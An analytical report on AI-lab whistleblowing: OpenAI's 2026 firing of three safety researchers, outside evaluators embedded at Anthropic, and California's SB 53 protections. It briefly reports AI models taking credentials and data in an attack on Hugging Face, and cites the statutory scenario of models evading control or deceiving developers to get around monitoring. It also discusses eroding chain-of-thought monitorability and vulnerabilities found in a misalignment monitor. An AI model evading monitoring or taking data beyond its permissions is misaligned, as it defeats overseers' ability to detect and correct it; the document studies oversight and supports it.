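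Regular figures on the reporting process would be more informative than any single case. AIWI suggests that companies track how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. The total alone would be ambiguous, since a year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to file one. If staff filed ten reports in a year and nine were anonymous, that would suggest they feared the consequences of signing. Anthropic would have good evidence that its safeguards work if nine of the ten were signed, the employees who signed them still worked at the company a year later, and two of the reports had delayed a release. Anthropic already has to document each report and update the board every quarter, so publishing totals without identifying details would take little extra work.

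## The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers, October 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, in the week of 28 September 2026, the same week it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. They deny this and believe they were fired because of their safety work. Anthropic's reporting process serves employees who think the company has broken its own rules, and it would do much less for an employee whom the company accused, as OpenAI accused these three, of breaking them.

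### What the three were working on

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers built them to get better results in maths and coding, but the written reasoning, or chain of thought, also lets people see what a model is trying to do. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. A company could lose monitorability by building a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

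Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a 2025 position paper about preserving monitorability, written before they joined OpenAI. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. At OpenAI, Korbak studied why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models. Balesni, a founding member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, worked on alignment evaluations. Wang helped lead the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

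The fullest account of the months before the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer, people at several AI companies were discussing efforts to build more opaque models. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt.

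Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

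Greenblatt therefore had two reasons to talk to OpenAI staff. His work for METR entitled him to some information about the attack, but his proposal concerned the design of new models, which OpenAI guarded much more closely. Permission to discuss one did not necessarily cover the other, though both could easily come up in the same conversation.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. But in early September he acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. On 9 September, Senator Richard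 Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company's changes could make future incidents harder to investigate.

Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the chats were set to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

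Using disappearing messages is weak evidence that someone leaked. As an invented example, suppose 200 people at OpenAI knew about the technique, one of them leaked it, and 60 of them, including the leaker, used disappearing messages. Finding the setting on someone's phone would raise the chance that they were the leaker from 1 in 200 to 1 in 60. Contact with Greenblatt would ordinarily raise that chance further, but Korbak's job required that contact and Balesni says he had permission.

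Searching personal phones also creates a problem for whistleblowers. An employee who refuses to unlock a phone looks guilty, and the employer can usually dismiss them at will. Agreeing may reveal correspondence with a lawyer, journalist or regulator that has nothing to do with the leak. Asking for chats with one named person, as Balesni describes, is less intrusive than a general search. A company could reduce the risk further by having an outside lawyer examine the phone and pass on only the relevant messages.

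### Allegations and answers

OpenAI has said little publicly about what each researcher did. Most of the specific allegations below come from the researchers' accounts of what the company told them.

| Researcher | Allegation | Answer | What neither side disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated improperly with METR and used an unapproved channel | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and used Signal |
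| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean he had leaked intellectual property | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared intellectual property | He worked with outsiders on an agreement between companies |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | She had access to the executive's email |

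The facts in the last column are far from independent proof. No outsider is known to have examined the Signal chats, the mail logs and OpenAI's rules together. The Journal's reporting supports much of the sequence of events but does not establish what the researchers told Greenblatt.

Korbak has given two slightly different accounts of his dismissal. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. He told the Journal that OpenAI cited a breach of trust by using "unsanctioned channels" with a third party. Since Greenblatt was METR's contractor, both accounts may refer to the same chats. An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that the company had not approved Signal but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

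The allegation against Wang concerned an executive's email, not Signal. OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and she says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before her dismissal. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, so she might have opened one, or perhaps several, without noticing. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access, which suggests that the company objected to something Wang did with it. Wang says she did not share the contents of the executive's email.

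Rumours also circulated inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo. Korbak and colleagues wrote that nobody had raised it with them, so they had been unable to respond.

### The open letter and OpenAI's replies

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They urged OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for outside evaluators, and to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor. They also wanted clear rules on how staff could work with outside safety organisations, but did not ask for their jobs back.

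In the letter, the researchers denied being the source of the leak to The Information and said the article had undermined their work on an agreement between companies. The claim about the article is plausible, because news that an opaque design makes models more powerful gives competitors a reason to copy it. But a researcher worried about the design could also have wanted the public to know about it, so their account does not settle whether they leaked.

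OpenAI first defended the dismissals on 1 October, telling the Journal that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). It later told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a memo to staff on 7 October, a research leader agreed strongly with the letter's recommendations. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI did not directly answer when asked which policies the three had broken.

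On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders made the accusation more serious when they published a note saying the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also wrote that OpenAI would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that it did not consider the breach a good-faith mistake. They did not describe the breach. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni had already invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

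The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three researchers still consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

### Why OpenAI may have been justified

The design of a leading model is among an AI company's most valuable trade secrets. When Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access, for example, it told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the high risk of leaks.

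Private messages on an unapproved app make that information harder to protect. If an employee uses the company's Slack, investigators can later check what she said, and the record may clear her. Disappearing messages can destroy that evidence, along with any evidence of guilt. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They do protect against hackers, but employers also need records. OpenAI's need was unusually strong because state attorneys general had asked it in August to preserve internal documents, and self-deleting messages about the Hugging Face investigation could have caused the company legal trouble.

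OpenAI also had good reason to worry about its own staff. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Nobody has connected the three researchers to that case, but it makes a strict leak investigation look less like an overreaction.

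OpenAI's silence about its evidence may also be justified. If one of the researchers had described an unreleased design to Greenblatt, OpenAI could hardly prove this publicly without revealing something about the design. Publishing the evidence could invade employees' privacy or lead to a lawsuit. thezvi, who is sceptical of the company, accepts that it could have legal, ethical and practical reasons to say nothing.

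Before the dismissals, OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of public criticism from these researchers. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Firing all three at once was a poor way to silence them, if that was leadership's aim, because it freed them to criticise the company full-time and drew Congress's attention.

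### Why the stated reason may be a pretext

Posts about human extinction did OpenAI little harm, but the three were also pressing for changes that could affect its products. An agreement against opaque models might have stopped OpenAI from using a technique that made its models more powerful. Wider access for METR might have exposed more failures. Balesni says that in the week he was fired, he saw auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why that was necessary after Altman's promise.

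Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, and he believes the company fired him for this. He and Balesni told Roose and Newton in an interview (*Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, 2026) that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The timing fits both their account and OpenAI's, since the leak investigation also followed the article of 1 September.

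Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that OpenAI's reasons for the firings were probably pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though all three meetings took place at the same time. That is not very strong evidence. If investigators found three people breaking rules in different ways, the reasons would differ, and a company worried about leaks might dismiss them all at once so that they couldn't warn each other. It is more suspicious that OpenAI gave the researchers nothing in writing and then told the public about a larger breach. A company can keep its secrets from the public and still tell an employee what she did wrong, especially if she already knows the secret.

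OpenAI may also have enforced its rules selectively. Searching enough phones and mailboxes at a technology company will probably show that many people have broken a rule. If other staff used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the researchers' violation, though real, would not fully explain why OpenAI fired them.

OpenAI's leaders might also have believed that one or more of the three had leaked the design, failed to prove it, and dismissed them for offences they could prove. The stated reason would then be a pretext, but the dismissals would not be retaliation for raising safety concerns. The suspicion could still have been unfair. The Indian Express reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, so many people could have leaked the design.

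### What evidence could settle the dispute

| Evidence | It would favour OpenAI if | It would favour the researchers if |
|---|---|---|
| Dated rules on contact with outsiders | OpenAI had clearly banned Signal for this work before the chats took place | OpenAI wrote or tightened the rules afterwards |
| Surviving messages with Greenblatt | They described unreleased model designs | They stayed within what OpenAI had authorised |
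| Mail logs and Wang's requests to IT | She opened many of the executive's emails on purpose or forwarded them | She opened one briefly, after asking to lose her access |
| Treatment of other staff | OpenAI dismissed others for similar conduct | OpenAI overlooked similar conduct by people who raised no concerns |
| Leadership's internal messages | Leaders considered dismissal only after seeing the findings | Leaders wanted the three gone before the investigation |

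Some of the Signal messages may no longer exist. The other evidence should be easier to recover, and OpenAI holds nearly all of it. Its board could ask an independent lawyer to review that evidence, interview the three researchers and publish a conclusion without revealing confidential information. WilmerHale did something similar after Altman's dismissal in 2023, though OpenAI published only a summary.

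On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Representative Greg Casar, wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to reply.

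Unlike a subpoena, a letter from members of Congress cannot compel an answer. OpenAI had replied on 31 August to Casar's earlier questions about the Hugging Face attack, but he objected in a follow-up letter that the company had not said what happened to the credentials and data its models took, or whether it would guarantee that nothing similar happened again. If OpenAI did answer the October letter, that does not seem to have resolved the public dispute. In late November, thezvi still considered it an open question whether the dismissals had been justified.

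The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The term fits Korbak to the extent that he warned people inside OpenAI about a danger. The letter also refers to sharing information with an outside safety group. The researchers say they did this only as part of their jobs and revealed no secrets. If that is true, OpenAI punished them for authorised work. Even if they did disclose confidential information, as OpenAI says, it would still matter whether the information revealed a danger to the public or only how a model worked.

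### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, over his handling of information once before. His case also involved a document he had shared with outsiders. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the team, for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, and it was unclear at the time what the two had leaked.

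thezvi's *OpenAI #8* recounts the version of events Aschenbrenner gave that June. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and the company reprimanded him. It later fired him for allegedly leaking a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI. He also said the company had told him the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than giving him another warning.

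An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disputed many of his later claims, including his description of its security. The memo's general warning now looks well founded, although he could have been right about security and still have broken a confidentiality rule. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that staff had taken security concerns to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

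Leadership may have had other reasons to distrust Aschenbrenner. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that he also appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Neither fact shows why OpenAI fired him.

The cases differ in how much OpenAI explained. Aschenbrenner says he learned exactly which document got him fired, so he could describe it publicly and argue that it was harmless. thezvi observes that this made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals. A company embarrassed after giving a specific reason has an incentive to be vague next time, even when the specific reason is good.

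Aschenbrenner and Balesni each said they had removed sensitive details from a document before sharing it with outside researchers. This leaves an employee exposed, because the company can later disagree about what was sensitive. OpenAI could avoid such disputes by having someone approve the exact version in writing. Balesni says he had a manager's general permission to discuss the subject, which offers much weaker protection.

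### How unclear rules deter colleagues

OpenAI won't say exactly why it fired the three researchers, so its remaining staff do not know what the three did. They can see that the researchers had criticised the company and worked closely with outsiders. If the unnamed breach was serious, most staff have nothing to fear, but they cannot tell how close their own behaviour comes to it. They may therefore become more cautious even if OpenAI acted fairly.

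Suppose a researcher talks to outside evaluators 40 times a year, and one conversation in a hundred would be grounds for dismissal under the company's unstated standard. A clear rule would let her avoid the few forbidden conversations and have all the others. Because she doesn't know which ones are forbidden, each conversation carries a 1 percent risk of dismissal, or about 33 percent over the year. If she has $3 million of unvested equity, her expected loss is $30,000 per conversation. She would probably talk to evaluators only when ordered to, and they would lose the harmless conversations along with the forbidden ones.

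The rules for the Hugging Face investigation seem to have been particularly unclear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies as the work went on, and that close communication was essential to building trust with METR. OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes helps only if staff can predict which mistakes it will consider good-faith.

The evidence that the dismissals frightened people is thin. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but he is an interested party and did not say how many had told him this. thezvi noted that OpenAI staff had not commented publicly on the firings. Their silence is striking because they often post their opinions, but OpenAI might have told them not to discuss a personnel matter, or they might have thought it unkind to.

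Staff were already cautious in 2024. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* reports that four current OpenAI employees signed that year's "Right to Warn" letter, all anonymously. In the week of the 2026 dismissals, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and criticised its risk culture, according to Mediafax. His resignation shows that people could still speak out, but he no longer had a job there to protect.

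Comparing behaviour before and after the dismissals would provide better evidence. OpenAI could count how often safety staff contact outside evaluators and how many concerns they raise internally. An outside body could survey staff on whether they would report a problem, similar to past surveys of employees at the US nuclear regulator. A fall in reports combined with growing fear of reprisal would support the researchers' warning.

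OpenAI could reduce the deterrent effect without revealing anything about the three researchers. It could tell staff which apps they may use with outsiders, which subjects they must never discuss, and who can approve a document within a day or two. thezvi called the clarity of those rules an early test of whether OpenAI was sincere in its support for the letter.

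## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

OpenAI's safety researchers had to judge for themselves how much they could tell METR. A company could remove some of that uncertainty by giving evaluators desks in its offices and telling staff to talk to them. A worried employee could then approach someone who doesn't report to the chief executive. But the evaluator would be an independent channel only if staff could describe the danger in useful detail without the company finding out who had spoken.

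### The September pledges

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing independent evaluators inside the company and said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", and Sam Altman promised them ongoing access similar to an employee's.

Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms.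 OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Even a limited right to publish is a large improvement on the terms of METR's early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR asked people not to describe those tests as audits.

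### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's internal design).

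Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Safety staff who talk to METR are therefore doing something the company has encouraged.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

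Anthropic compared METR's work inside the company to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The comparison overstates how secure METR's access is. A bank cannot remove its inspectors, but Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and no law requires it to let METR stay.

METR does not depend on Anthropic for money. It says on its website, in *Featured Research*, that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. In August METR announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But METR still needs the companies' permission to do much of its work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at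 a cost".

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the broadest.

| Tier | Evaluator named so far | What it can see | Whether it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions it can publicly dispute |
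| Third | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | On similar terms to the second tier |

A concern that an employee shared with SecureBio might therefore never become public if Anthropic objected. METR has more freedom but a very small team. Anthropic has about 930 employees for each METR evaluator, going by LinkedIn's July count. Most employees probably won't meet an evaluator through their work and would have to seek one out, which colleagues might notice.

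### What OpenAI has allowed

OpenAI tried a smaller arrangement with METR and Redwood Research. One employee from each spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had published the results of a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, before either chief executive made his pledge.

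If a company allows an outside evaluator to test its monitoring, executives would find the evaluator's warnings harder to put off than an employee's, because the evaluator can publish the weaknesses.

The earlier inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows more about how OpenAI handles access and redactions. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood said they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments but, apart from the redactions, removed nothing important to their conclusions.

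The evaluators stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had worried that the report would deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may also hesitate to press a company about an employee's complaint.

OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other assessors fell short of Altman's promise, in the view of the three researchers it had dismissed.

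### Raising a concern about an unmonitorable model

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic learns that the company plans to use a new architecture in which the model does most of its reasoning without writing it down. She believes nobody could monitor that reasoning. This case is invented, and there is no public evidence of such a plan.

She could start by telling her manager, or colleagues who already know about the design. A report under the Responsible Scaling Policy would help her only if choosing an opaque design broke one of the policy's rules, which it might not.

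She could also approach METR. The table gives one reading of how much she could say under the published terms.

| What she might share | Does the architecture exclusion cover it? | What METR could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief that the next model will be much harder to monitor | Probably not | Ask Anthropic how it plans to monitor the model |
| Results of monitoring tests on a small prototype | Probably not, unless they reveal the design | Ask to repeat the tests, then publish its assessment |
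| The fact that the model will reason without writing | Unclear | Ask Anthropic whether it may discuss the subject |
| Documents explaining how the design works | Yes | Decline to read them |

The exclusion causes the most trouble when the architecture itself is the danger. METR could test a finished model without knowing its design, for example by prompting it to misbehave and counting how often a monitor notices. But Anthropic has not yet trained this model, so the design documents are the main evidence. If METR has to wait for a finished model, its warning will come after Anthropic has paid for the training run, when leadership will be much less willing to change course.

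Tests on a prototype would help somewhat. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 planted misbehaviours in the current model but only 60 in the prototype. METR could see that monitoring had become worse but not why. Anthropic might reply, perhaps correctly, that nobody had yet adapted the monitor to the new design and that the figure would recover. To judge that reply, METR would need to know how the prototype reasons, which it could not learn without some information about the architecture.

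METR would probably take the researcher seriously, since it argued publicly in March 2025 that legible reasoning is valuable for safety. It could report that the architecture exclusion had prevented it from assessing whether the planned model could be monitored. Readers would then at least know what to ask Anthropic. A director who read the assessment could demand the design documents, because the exclusion doesn't apply to the board. But under the published terms, METR can examine and report but cannot stop a training run.

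The researcher is only partly protected. Anthropic's request that staff share information with METR should protect her when she describes her general worry. If she hands over a design document, she breaks an explicit rule, and Anthropic could truthfully cite that as its reason for dismissing her. She could also break the rule in a single conversation, because the METR employee would naturally ask why the model would be harder to monitor, and an honest, complete answer would describe the architecture.

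Anthropic might also find out that she had spoken to METR. The METR team uses Anthropic's laptops and internal tools, so the company may be able to read messages sent to the team. If METR suddenly asked about monitoring a design that few people knew about, leadership could guess who had told METR.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. These interviews would work best if METR chose whom to interview and managers never saw the list. METR could also make its sources harder to identify by routinely asking many researchers the same questions.

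The METR team is therefore only a partly independent channel. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing a conclusion, but it can block publication of the evidence this researcher most needs to share, and it may be able to identify her. She would still be in a better position than an OpenAI researcher who remembers what happened to Korbak and Balesni.

### The case for limits

Companies have good reasons to protect their designs. METR works with several competitors, and an evaluator who has understood one company's architecture will still know it when working with the next. Attackers have also targeted METR, which in August disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that held several companies' designs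 would attract more determined attackers.

Publishing a finding can also make a danger worse. In November, METR used internal Anthropic data and interviews with the company's researchers to estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said "We redacted a lot" and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them might show others how to go faster.

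McCandlish said this review had begun before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The review still shows how much a company may want to redact. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Readers can see those conclusions but must trust part of the reasoning behind them.

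Despite the redactions, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote publicly that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold matters because a doubling in the pace of progress can help trigger Anthropic's commitment to delay. An Anthropic employee who reached the same conclusion from confidential data could not easily have published it. Embedded evaluators probably help internal dissent most by giving staff public findings that they can cite against their leaders without disclosing anything themselves.

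Reuters describes two further measures that the companies and evaluators have discussed to prevent leaks. The first would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR would then need more staff, but employees could still talk freely to its teams. The second would have company employees watch the evaluators work. That would ruin the arrangement as a channel for dissent, because few people will criticise an executive in front of a colleague who may report back.

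If METR accepted a ban on working for two companies at once, Anthropic could reasonably let one or two evaluators read an architecture on a company machine. They would publish only their judgement of whether people could monitor the model. Some risk of a leak would remain, but without this access an outside evaluator has little chance of assessing a dangerous design before the company builds it.

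### What the White House accord adds

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after the chief executives' pledges and before Anthropic's agreement with METR. The one-page document includes four safety measures. One is independent evaluation, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

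The accord extends the principle of outside review beyond Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not specify how the reviews should work. Trump has called it "morally binding", which means a company could break it without legal penalty. A company could probably also satisfy it by choosing an auditor who reads the documents executives provide and never speaks to an employee. Published accounts of the accord mention no right for staff to approach an auditor and no protection for those who do.

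Evaluators set out more demanding conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. That protection seems to be meant mainly for the evaluators themselves, although employees who talk to them have more to lose. If a company retaliated against METR by withdrawing its access, METR would still have its funding and could work elsewhere, but an employee fired for talking to METR would lose her salary and unvested equity.

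## Whistleblower law and company reporting policies

No US federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has written separate laws for particular industries, which protect railway workers who report safety hazards but not AI researchers who do the same. State law therefore matters more, especially in California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. LawAI considered section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for AI staff. It forbids retaliation against workers who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company, but it does not protect those who report a danger that no law prohibits. California filled part of that gap with SB 53 in September 2025.

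### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created safety duties for AI developers and added a chapter on whistleblowers to the Labor Code. The law applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (full text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

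The new chapter protects a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, or deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The definition clearly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it probably would not have covered Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic. The statute leaves open how much of a person's job must concern these risks, which matters for security engineers and others who deal with them only occasionally.

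A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. The first is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

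- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The threshold applies to foreseeable harm, so employees don't have to wait for 50 people to be hurt. But the definition excludes a great deal. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides excellent help with conventional explosives, which are not on the list of weapons. An employee who reported this danger might have no protection even if hundreds of lives were at risk. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would have given little help to the Google staff who opposed classified military work.

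The second kind of problem is a violation of the duties SB 53 places on developers, and this may be the more useful category. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. An employee who sees the company break its framework can therefore report a violation of law without showing that 50 people were in danger. The company can still loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

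Employees who are not "covered" can also report these violations under section 1102.5. They lack protection only for reporting a danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule.

Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out the press, private evaluators and the public. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, or whether an outside director has "authority over" a researcher several levels down. A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports, and it must tell covered employees about their rights.

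### The anonymous internal process

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update an employee who makes a report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report.

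Directors could also use the monthly updates to question an anonymous reporter, since a company that can send updates to an unnamed person can also send her questions. If the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring had used this process instead of email, and their concern had qualified, the directors should have heard about it within three months under the quarterly rule.

Three months is a long time when a release is weeks away. The statute sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, gives the employee no appeal and does not require an outside investigator. The US nuclear regulator's procedure has deadlines and an appeal, though staff hesitate to use it.

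### Proving retaliation

SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to challenge a pretext for dismissal. She must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that her report was a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. The company would win on that point under the ordinary civil standard, but it would probably lose under the stricter one, because 60 percent is well short of clear and convincing.

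This rule would matter a great deal in a dispute like the one over Korbak, Balesni and Wang, because OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence and has declined to describe the "significant breach of trust" it alleges. A company can withhold those details in a public statement, but in a case under SB 53 it would have to produce convincing evidence or lose. The researchers would first have to show that the law protected something they had reported. Korbak's warnings to colleagues about monitorability might qualify, if they went to the right people and concerned a catastrophic risk or a broken framework.

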